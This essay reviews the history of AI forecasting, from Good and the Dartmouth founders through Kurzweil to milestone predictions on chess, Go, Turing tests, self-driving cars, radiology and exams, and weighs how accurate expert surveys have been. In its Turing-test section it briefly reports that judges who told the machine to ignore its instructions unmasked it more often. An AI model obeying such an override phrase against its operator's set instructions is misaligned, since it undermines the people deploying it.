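In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only a million of those years were in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times as much, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. Good put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, based on the number of neurons in the human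 cortex. He offered no calculation for his date of 1978, which was a guess at when somebody would have learned to build the lizard-level machine, since nobody knew how in 1962.

He also said that if he was wrong, people might have to settle for machines with an immense memory and a modicum of intelligence. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would look uninspired by the standards of gifted people. That describes the language models of the early 2020s well.

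In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he had postponed his central date by 15 years, to 1994. Good's *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) still put the machine only "a few decades" away and proposed an association to deal with its dangers.

### How much of the hype was real

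Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, tracked down the originals of many such predictions to read them in context. He concluded that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, when some of AI's founders thought human-level machine intelligence might need only a couple of decades of work. But he also found that people commonly exaggerate the hype, often by quoting a sentence out of context.

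Muehlhauser's main example is Simon's 1960 sentence that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same essay, which is about whether machines would manage corporations, Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in rough or changeable surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was talking about human-level machine intelligence.

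That reading is probably too generous. Comparative advantage determines who should do a job, and it can favour people even when machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or conduct two negotiations, while a person can process five invoices or conduct one negotiation. Each negotiation the machine conducts leaves 50 invoices unprocessed, while each one the person conducts leaves only five, so the firm should leave the negotiating to the person. Simon could therefore consistently believe that machines would be able to do all work by 1980 and that people would still have jobs. He introduced the first claim with "technologically" and the second with "economically", which suggests that he believed both.

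The first claim was wrong. But the context shows that Simon wasn't predicting a world without human work, though people who quote the sentence alone tend to imply he was. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judges that the essay's predictions about how people and machines would divide work have held up "remarkably well", perhaps unlike Simon's better-known forecasts about AI.

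The Dartmouth proposal was also more modest than it is sometimes remembered, as a promise to solve AI in a summer. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men and two months, and hoped for a significant advance on "one or more" of their problems. They never promised to complete the tasks, although Armstrong and colleagues call the predictions very wrong because nobody had completed those tasks even by 2014. The proposers do seem to have hoped for more than they wrote. McCarthy recalled at a conference in 2006 that the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought".

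One of the most dramatic quotations is also the least trustworthy. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that a few months after it reached genius level its powers would be "incalculable". According to the histories that Muehlhauser consulted, Minsky vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. He later called the quotation "made up".

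A denial is weak evidence when the prediction would embarrass the person denying it, but there are other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computer systems during his visit.

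Minsky's own account of what he believed in 1970 is also uncertain. He remembered agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Minsky's 1967 book is better evidence that he was overconfident, because nobody disputes what he wrote there. He was "convinced" that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and he was wrong.

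Others at the time expected slower progress. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own until 1980. Licklider wanted to use the years before then to develop close cooperation between people and computers, and remarked that those years "may be 10 or 500". Muehlhauser guesses that he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, if he had talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky, but thinks that after more than 40 hours he would have been closer to Shannon's caution. He admits that he made this guess knowing how things turned out.

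### Why the founders were confident

Many early researchers thought that chess contained the core of intelligence. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum and AI historian Pamela McCorduck later wrote that these young scientists believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The scientists thought they could isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. On that view, a program that played great chess would be most of the way to general intelligence, and programs could already play a little chess.

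Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed out that plenty of brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and plenty of brilliant people play chess badly. That evidence was available in 1957 but seems not to have bothered anyone much, perhaps because researchers judged how hard a task would be for a computer by how hard they found it themselves. Computers could already do long calculations that only very able people could manage, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the Dartmouth group saw no reason to think that parsing an English sentence, which any child can do, would be much harder. In practice, the tasks people find easy have tended to be the harder ones for computers. Abstract reasoning takes a computer relatively little work, while seeing and moving take an enormous amount. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec.

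The founders also had good records. They had spent years making simple models of complicated problems and improving the models until they worked. Intelligence looked like another problem of the same kind.

All this encouraged them to treat a working program as the start of steady progress toward machine intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy". Simple systems often worked only because their problems were small. If a program chooses among ten actions at each step and checks every sequence, it has 1,000 sequences to check in a three-step problem and 10²⁰ in a twenty-step one. At a million sequences a second, the longer problem would take about three million years. Good programs avoid most of that search, but success on three steps is weak evidence that they can avoid enough of it on twenty.

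Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, saw the mood change at MIT. When he was a first-year student in 1974, the AI laboratory was in "explosive growth", and he wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

Another mistake was to suppose that computers were already nearly powerful enough. The Dartmouth proposal conceded that existing machines might be too small and slow to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but said "the major obstacle" was the inability to write programs that took full advantage of them. The IBM 701, a leading computer of the time, had 73,728 bits of memory. A small modern language model, with a billion numbers stored at 16 bits each, needs more than 200,000 times as much. In 1961 Minsky still thought it possible that an IBM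 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

It is sometimes reasonable to expect progress to continue as it has so far. Language models kept improving for years as companies enlarged them, and people who dismissed the early ones as toys were wrong. In the 1960s, though, the researchers had only a few small programs and no measurements showing that the same methods kept working as problems grew.

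### Two slumps and a silence about dates

Governments noticed the missed promises before most of the dates in the table had passed. In 1966 an advisory committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text, and that "none is in immediate prospect". The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report on AI for the British government, which used it as the basis for ending support at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding at about the same time.

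Many histories date the first AI winter from that year, but historians disagree about how severe it was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote one of the histories Muehlhauser read, calls the decade from 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful products kept total funding up. Historians seem to agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers understood that general intelligence would be very hard to build. Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow task.

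Expert systems made money. One called R1 configured orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

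Muehlhauser thinks that this boom was mainly about narrow commercial products, though people often count it as a second round of the same failed prediction. The press sometimes promised more, and the Japanese plan sounded more ambitious, but its ten years ended without a machine of general intelligence. Senior researchers mostly tried to lower expectations. Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, said that expert systems largely used twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper.

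The phrase "AI winter" comes from one of these warnings. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, the moderator Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. McDermott urged his colleagues to prevent an "AI Winter" by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The slump came anyway at the end of the decade.

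The embarrassment also made experts less willing to publish forecasts. One collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level machine intelligence contains only three made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, though Muehlhauser criticises the collection's coverage. McCarthy's estimate from this period, "five to 500 years", is so wide that it seems to reflect the same caution.

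We can't infer what experts privately expected from a two-decade gap in the published forecasts. Some may have thought machine intelligence was a century away, and others may have kept a hopeful date to themselves. A few confident people in the field's first fifteen years made a disproportionate share of the recorded predictions that it would come soon.

### Forecasts from computing power

All three forecasts from the quiet years used the same method, which owed little to how well AI programs were doing at the time.

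1. Estimate how many operations a second the human brain performs.
2. Plot how much computing power people can buy each year. It has grown by a roughly constant factor, so the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
3. Extend the line until it reaches the estimate for the brain.

The method tolerates large errors. If the estimate for the brain is a thousand times too low, the predicted date is only about ten doublings too early, or twenty years if computing power doubles every two years. Its weakness is that it dates only the hardware and relies on the programs being ready soon afterwards. The Dartmouth group had assumed instead that the hardware was nearly good enough and only the programs were missing.

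In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that a humanlike machine would need ten trillion operations a second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s, so he was right about the hardware. No human-level machine followed, either because his figure for the brain was too low or because nobody had the necessary programs.

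Ray Kurzweil used a figure about 2,000 times higher, 20 million billion calculations a second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that an ordinary buyer could afford that much computing by 2019. *Kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on the sceptic's blog Future and Cosmos, compared this with an Apple computer costing more than $10,000, which performed about 11 trillion calculations a second. That is about 1,800 times too few, a shortfall of nearly eleven doublings. A graphics card would have been a fairer comparison, but would only have narrowed the gap.

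Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" covered the growth of computing, the evolution of life and the history of technology. Armstrong and colleagues could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with it. They tested it by imagining small changes to the past. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed the Renaissance, so there is little reason to think a law fixes the dates of such events. The trend in computing does much better on the same test, because it has continued through several complete changes of technology.

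Kurzweil also published long lists of specific predictions with dates, which few forecasters do. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, allowing until 2011 for each to come true. Of the 531 judgements, 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group of volunteers was harsher, with 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side, according to *Assessing Kurzweil*, an earlier account of the same exercise. That group did not work through the statements in random order, so its result deserves less weight. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%).

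The predictions for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that when 34 volunteers judged 105 of them, 24% of the verdicts were on the true side, 52% were "false" and 15% were "weakly false". Many of the worst misses concerned virtual reality, such as the prediction that telephone calls would have three-dimensional images so convincing that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room.

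These percentages depend on how the assessors divided up the text. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so one sentence about a technology that never arrived counted as both a miss and a hit. There is also no comparison group, since hardly anyone else in 1999 wrote down a hundred dated predictions. Armstrong and colleagues found 42% impressive for claims as specific as many of Kurzweil's. But because he scored himself much higher, at around 90%, they thought he wasn't learning much from his mistakes, and they trusted his trend lines more than his judgement.

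Kurzweil's best-known prediction about machine intelligence is still open. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a strict version of Turing's test by 2029.

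## How have forecasts of particular feats fared?

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is a milestone forecast, a prediction about one specific feat. Milestone forecasts are easier to judge than predictions of machine intelligence in general, because many of the feats have happened and the error is the number of years between the predicted and actual dates. Below, a forecast is "too early" if its date came before the feat and "too late" if its date came after.

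### Chess

Simon's ten-year forecast of 1957 was thirty years too early. As it failed, some strong players became confident that machines would never catch up. One was David Levy, a Scottish International Master, the title below grandmaster. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes him from about 1973, when he doubted that a program would earn that title before 2000. He thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1979, after a hard-fought win against a program, he was sure that a computer would become world champion.

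Hofstadter made a different guess that year in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He thought a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence and human moods, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this speculation and gave no date, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had already called the guess thoroughly disproved after an earlier match in 1996, which Kasparov won. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Davis pointed out that Deep Blue could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" But he thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the machine was weak. Fifteen months later an improved Deep Blue won the rematch.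 Davis had allowed for that possibility, and he may still be right that a reasoner who can step back is far more capable in general, but Hofstadter was wrong to think that winning at chess required this ability.

At a press conference in January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied, "No way." Ten months later Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students without official sponsorship, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, as its creators recount in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990).

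In 1986 Levy plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached world-champion level in 1994, three years too early. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the world computer championship gave their own dates. Their median answer was about 2000, three years too late, according to *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among players and programmers. The mean was 2005, excluding at least one person who answered "never". Levy himself answered 2014, which was much less accurate than his trend line.

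Knowing the obstacles in detail made Robert Hyatt's forecast worse. Hyatt, who wrote the program that had won the 1986 world computer championship, answered 2000 in the poll. By 1993 he had moved his date to between 2010 and 2020, which raised his error from 3 years to at least 13. In the meantime he had studied one hard problem, how a program can tell whether a lone advanced pawn will win the game or become a burden. He also doubted that Deep Blue would look 14 half-moves ahead. He was roughly right, since it typically looked 12 half-moves ahead and went deeper only in selected lines, but it still won.

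The trend line worked because chess strength depended on computing power, which engineers could buy. Looking one half-move further ahead took about six times as much computing and added roughly 200 rating points. Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions a second and played at slightly above 2600, and Hsu later put champion level at about 2900. Closing that 300-point gap should have required searching 1.5 half-moves deeper, which takes about 15 times the speed (6^1.5). The team planned a thousandfold increase for 1992 and thought this alone might well be enough to beat Kasparov.

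Deep Blue arrived five years later than forecast. It searched about 200 million positions a second, some 270 times as many as Deep Thought, and won the six-game match by a single point. Searching deeper seems to have improved play less near the top level. Levy (1997) concluded only that Deep Blue was among the world's four best players, so machines may have beaten the champion and become better than any human in different years.

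### Go

After 1997, critics of game-playing programs turned to Go, in which two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines to surround territory. In July 1997 the *New York Times* quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at the game, or "maybe even longer". According to Smithsonian's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, the newspaper said such a win would show that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing.

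Hut's remark wasn't an expert forecast of AI, though people often repeat it as one. But specialists had similar doubts. Jonathan Schaeffer had been writing game-playing programs for decades at the University of Alberta. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (July 2014), he said that ten years earlier he had not expected a computer to beat Go's grandmasters in his lifetime. By 2014 he thought it plausible that one would do so soon.

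Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in May 2014 that it might take ten years for a program to beat a top professional without a head start, and added that he didn't like making predictions. At the time, Crazy Stone needed a head start of four stones to win.

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. When DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said he had expected to wait another five to ten years. The Korean champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's next opponent, was confident that he could win "at least this time", but he lost 4–1 in March.

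Hut's forecast was off by at least 81 years and Coulom's by eight, but each overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Hut allowed a hundred years for something that took 19, and Coulom allowed ten for something that took less than two. Coulom, who was one of the best-informed people in the world on the subject, had more reason for caution because progress had slowed in the years just before he spoke.

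The method that won at chess had not worked for Go, for two reasons. A chess player usually has about 38 legal moves and a Go player up to 250, so looking four half-moves ahead means checking about two million sequences in chess and up to four billion in Go. Chess programs could also evaluate a position tolerably well by adding up the value of the pieces, but nobody knew how to write a formula for evaluating a Go position.

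Around 2006 programmers found a way to do without the formula. The program played random moves from a given position to the end of the game, thousands of times, and counted how often each side won. If random play led to a win 73% of the time after move A and only 54% after move B, it chose A. This method, Monte Carlo tree search, took programs from beginner level to strong amateur. AlphaGo added two neural networks that together did what people had called intuition. They were trained on games between strong human players and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. One picked out a handful of promising moves, so the program could ignore the rest. The other estimated who was winning, so the program didn't need to search hundreds of moves to the end of the game.

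Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had led the design of Deep Blue's hardware, correctly predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that a champion-level Go machine was possible within ten years. He was wrong about the method. He expected a brute-force machine that would search more than 100 trillion positions a second, about a million times as many as Deep Blue could in practice. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

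### Conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing forecast that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of questioners for five minutes, but none had done so by that year. His guess about hardware was more accurate. He had allowed the machine about a billion binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary home computers had about that much by then, but nobody had a program that could use it to hold a conversation.

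Language models changed this in the 2020s. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) had judges talk online to a single partner and decide whether it was human. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games and correctly identified real people in 66%. The test was easier than Turing's because judges never compared a machine with a person side by side.

Two years later, the same researchers used the three-player form in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from a website for paid research participants. Each judge exchanged text messages with a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The published analysis covers 1,023 games. The percentages below are the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

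| Machine | Students | Paid volunteers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told only to seem human | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 17% | 25% | 21% |

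GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With those instructions it easily passed Turing's threshold of 30%, and judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the actual human. Without the instructions it passed with one group and narrowly failed with the other.

Turing's threshold looks low given that ELIZA, a program nearly sixty years old that mostly turned people's statements back into questions, came within seven points of it overall. Many judges did little probing. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who said something bizarre, or told the machine to ignore its instructions, were the most accurate, but few tried either.

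In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin (2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the machine for a person. Temtsin concludes that claims of a pass are premature, and notes that participants needed more than five minutes to decide. The experiment used GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4.5, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to time. The result is still a good reason to doubt that machines had passed a test without a time limit by early 2025. But Turing's forecast specified five minutes, and by that standard it came true about 25 years late.

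### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane thought computers were suited to work that people can reduce to rules. They expected computers to struggle with tasks like turning a truck left across oncoming traffic. The driver has to handle a stream of sights and sounds, and they found it hard to imagine anyone discovering a set of rules for doing that.

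The evidence that year supported them. In March 2004 DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and the best covered about seven of the roughly 140 miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005. In 2010 Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. In October 2020 its sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

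Levy and Murnane gave no date, so their error can't be measured in years. They were probably right that nobody would write down the rules for making a left turn. Engineers instead trained networks on examples to recognise what was on the road, much as others did for translation and Go.

The industry's own forecasts then proved too optimistic. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. The Phoenix service opened to everyone in 2020, three years after that deadline. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla did not start a robotaxi service until June 2025, when it put a small number of cars on the road in Austin, Texas, with an employee riding in each.

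In early 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and the Chinese company Baidu was running a comparable service. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in some cities, but most of the world's drivers still have their jobs. A 2004 prediction that a computer would not drive in traffic was wrong within a few years, and a 2016 prediction that nobody born that year would need a driving licence also looks likely to be wrong.

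The promises failed partly because a car can perform well in a demonstration long before it is safe enough to offer as a service. American roads have slightly more than one death for every 100 million miles driven. A car that completes 10,000 miles without trouble has covered about one ten-thousandth of the distance over which human drivers average one death. The engineers still had to make the cars handle rare events that hardly appear in a demonstration.

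### Radiology and exams

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years (by 2021), though he allowed that it might take ten (until late 2026).

In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology, which was among the best-paid specialties in medicine. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

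Programs can match specialists at finding particular abnormalities in particular kinds of scan. But a radiologist also chooses which scan to take, talks to other doctors, compares the image with the patient's history and takes legal responsibility for the result. Most programs look for only a few conditions, so a hospital still needs someone to check for the others. Faster reading may also encourage doctors to order more scans, which would create more work for radiologists.

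Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast, because following it would have done more harm. A radiologist in the United States trains for about five years after medical school. If hospitals had taken no trainees for the five years after 2016, the country would have lost around 5,000 new specialists it turned out to need. Even if Hinton had been right about the machines, he could still have been wrong to tell hospitals to act before the machines had been shown to work.

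Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, underestimated how well AI would do on written exams. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a midterm from his labour economics course, and it earned a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, at even odds that no AI would get an A on at least five out of six of Caplan's exams by January 2029.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4. Caplan gave it the same midterm and awarded it an A, with a score that would have been among the best in the class. The bet covered six exams, so this one did not settle it, but Caplan, who had a long record of winning such bets, said publicly that he expected to lose. His mistake was much like the one Bengio later found in his own thinking. Caplan had judged the next model, which was about to come out, by the failures of the current one.

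### How large were the errors?

The table leaves out Hofstadter, and Levy and Murnane, because they gave no dates.

| Forecast | Made | Date given | What happened | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: machine fools 30% of judges (Turing) | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 | About 25 too early |
| Chess: computer champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 30 too early |
| Chess: champion level, from a trend line (David Levy) | 1986 | 1994 | 1997 | 3 too early |
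| Chess: no grandmaster loses to a computer before 2000 (Kasparov) | 1988 | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least 11 too late |
| Chess: computer champion, median of 43 answers | 1989 | About 2000 | 1997 | 3 too late |
| Chess: computer champion (David Levy's own answer) | 1989 | 2014 | 1997 | 17 too late |
| Chess: computer champion (Hyatt) | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 1997 | 13 to 23 too late |
| Go: computer beats the best humans (Hut) | 1997 | 2097 or later | 2016 | At least 81 too late |
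| Go: champion-level machine (Hsu) | 2007 | By 2017 | 2016 | None |
| Go: computer beats a top professional (Coulom) | 2014 | 2024 | 2016 | 8 too late |
| Driving: ordinary people can ride (Brin) | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 3 too early |
| Driving: a million Tesla robotaxis (Musk) | 2019 | 2020 | Service only starting in 2025 | More than 4 too early |
| Radiology: no need for new trainees (Hinton) | 2016 | 2021 | Record training places in 2025 | At least 4 too early |
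| Exams: no run of A grades before 2029 (Caplan) | 2023 | 2029 or later | First A in 2023 | About 6 too late, if one exam is a fair guide |

The later rows fit fairly well with the idea that people underestimate machines at pure reasoning and overestimate them at physical work, but the two oldest forecasts don't. Turing's forecast about conversation and Simon's about chess were both decades too early. Doubters made the large errors about mental feats only after researchers had methods that improved steadily with more computing or more data. Even then, some optimists were too early, such as the Deep Thought team with its hopes for 1992, but they missed by a few years, while the doubters often missed by ten or more.

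Radiology doesn't fit either, since reading a scan involves no physical work. The more useful distinction is between a feat a machine has to perform once, in front of witnesses, and a job it has to do reliably, at a price people will pay and under rules that allow it. AlphaGo needed to win three games out of five, while Waymo needed millions of uneventful miles, permits, cars and customers before most people could call driving solved, and had to repeat much of that in each new city.

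Brooks gives GPS as an example from outside AI. The United States began launching the satellites in 1978 to help bombers hit their targets, but first used them operationally in 1991. The military generally accepted the system only in the early 2000s, after it was nearly cancelled several times. In the same essay, Brooks criticizes a 2017 news story predicting that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. By his count, no robots were doing that work at the time, and there had been no realistic demonstrations of any. The forecast is not due until 2037 at the latest, but it did not account for the need to first build robots that could do the work or for the long delay before they would be widely used.

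## What do surveys and collections of predictions show?

People remember Kasparov's "No way" and Hinton's advice about radiologists because both turned out so badly. Such remarks can't show what most experts expected. Finding that out requires asking many experts the same question, or gathering every prediction available and counting them.

The earliest survey Muehlhauser could find is from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years (the figures are rounded). No such machine existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so only the last group was right.

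Michie took this poll only five years after Minsky wrote that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. The founders' famous dates were never the settled opinion of the field, since two in five of the colleagues polled expected to wait more than half a century. The middle respondent was in the 20-to-50-year group and was wrong. The doubters were right, but their answer didn't require much knowledge, because "more than 50 years" covers 2023 as well as 2500. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were.

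The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was in 2005, so for the years in between we have to rely on what individuals chose to publish.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the 95 that were about when a machine would match human thinking. Sixty-two came from people with relevant expertise and 33 from journalists, writers and amateurs.

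Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. This made the predictions comparable but discarded the forecasters' uncertainty. McCarthy's "five to 500 years," for example, would become a single date.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the expected death.

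The second joke is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make the work sound important but too late for anyone to check the forecast before the forecaster retires. The predictions gave this some support, since 21 of the 62 by experts and 13 of the 33 by non-experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called the expert figure weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

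They were more troubled that expertise seemed to matter so little. The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, and the number of years they expected to wait followed almost the same pattern as the non-experts'. The pattern also resembled that of 15 predictions that had already failed. They concluded that no category of forecaster differed noticeably from the rest.

The disagreement is the most solid of these findings. If two experts name dates fifty years apart, we already know that at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because mainly short forecasts had had time to fail by 2012. The failures show that earlier forecasters also often said "about twenty years", but not that later forecasters will be wrong too. An expert who said in 2011 that machine intelligence was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a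 date between 2027 and 2036, and none of those years has come yet.

Muehlhauser had a different complaint, which was that the collection came from too small a world. He looked at 65 forecasts by individuals in a data set that grew out of the same search, and found that about 70% came from three narrow groups:

- the earliest AI scientists
- a close circle of futurists who met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s
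- people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

The Singularity Institute had grown out of that circle of futurists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website it had created. The searchers probably found these forecasts because they already knew where to look. Muehlhauser found several others that the collection had missed, and suspected that people who spent time with machine-learning researchers would have found quite a different set.

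This seriously weakens any claim about which date experts favour. If a dozen friends talk about AI every week and all settle on 2030, their twelve predictions amount to little more than one opinion. It does less to weaken the finding that experts disagree. If a narrow group can't agree to within fifty years, we have little reason to think a broader one would.

### Why experts should be expected to do badly

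Armstrong and Sotala thought that the poor accuracy of these predictions was to be expected, given what psychologists know about expert judgement. People become good at judging things when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly, can break it into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns within a day whether the forecast was right, and can make thousands of forecasts in a career. Someone who predicted in 1990 that machines would match people by 2015 had to wait 25 years to learn whether that one forecast was right.

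Only one of the conditions considered, that everybody expects some mistakes, clearly favoured AI forecasters. Forecasters could have improved their chances by breaking the problem down or making shorter-term predictions along the way, but a surprising number reported only a feeling.

Some kinds of progress are also much easier to date than others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", which takes plenty of hard work and money, from insight, which takes an idea nobody has had yet. We can date grind reasonably well. Studios often release video games late, for example, but rarely very late, even though making one takes a lot of creative work. The steady growth of computing power is grind on a very large scale. Forecasts based on computing power, such as Moravec's, treat machine intelligence as grind too, but Armstrong and Sotala found that many of the forecasters never showed that it could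 be built without a new insight.

Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, and that the age of this one was a hint that a solution probably wasn't near. Fourteen years later, in November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the conjecture.

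That doesn't make their remark foolish. If all we knew about a problem was that it had been open for 153 years, we might treat 2012 as a random point in the time it would stay open. The chance that it would stay open for at least another 14 years is then 153 ÷ (153 + 14), or about 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of a solution in that time. By this estimate, the proof came surprisingly early, but not astonishingly so.

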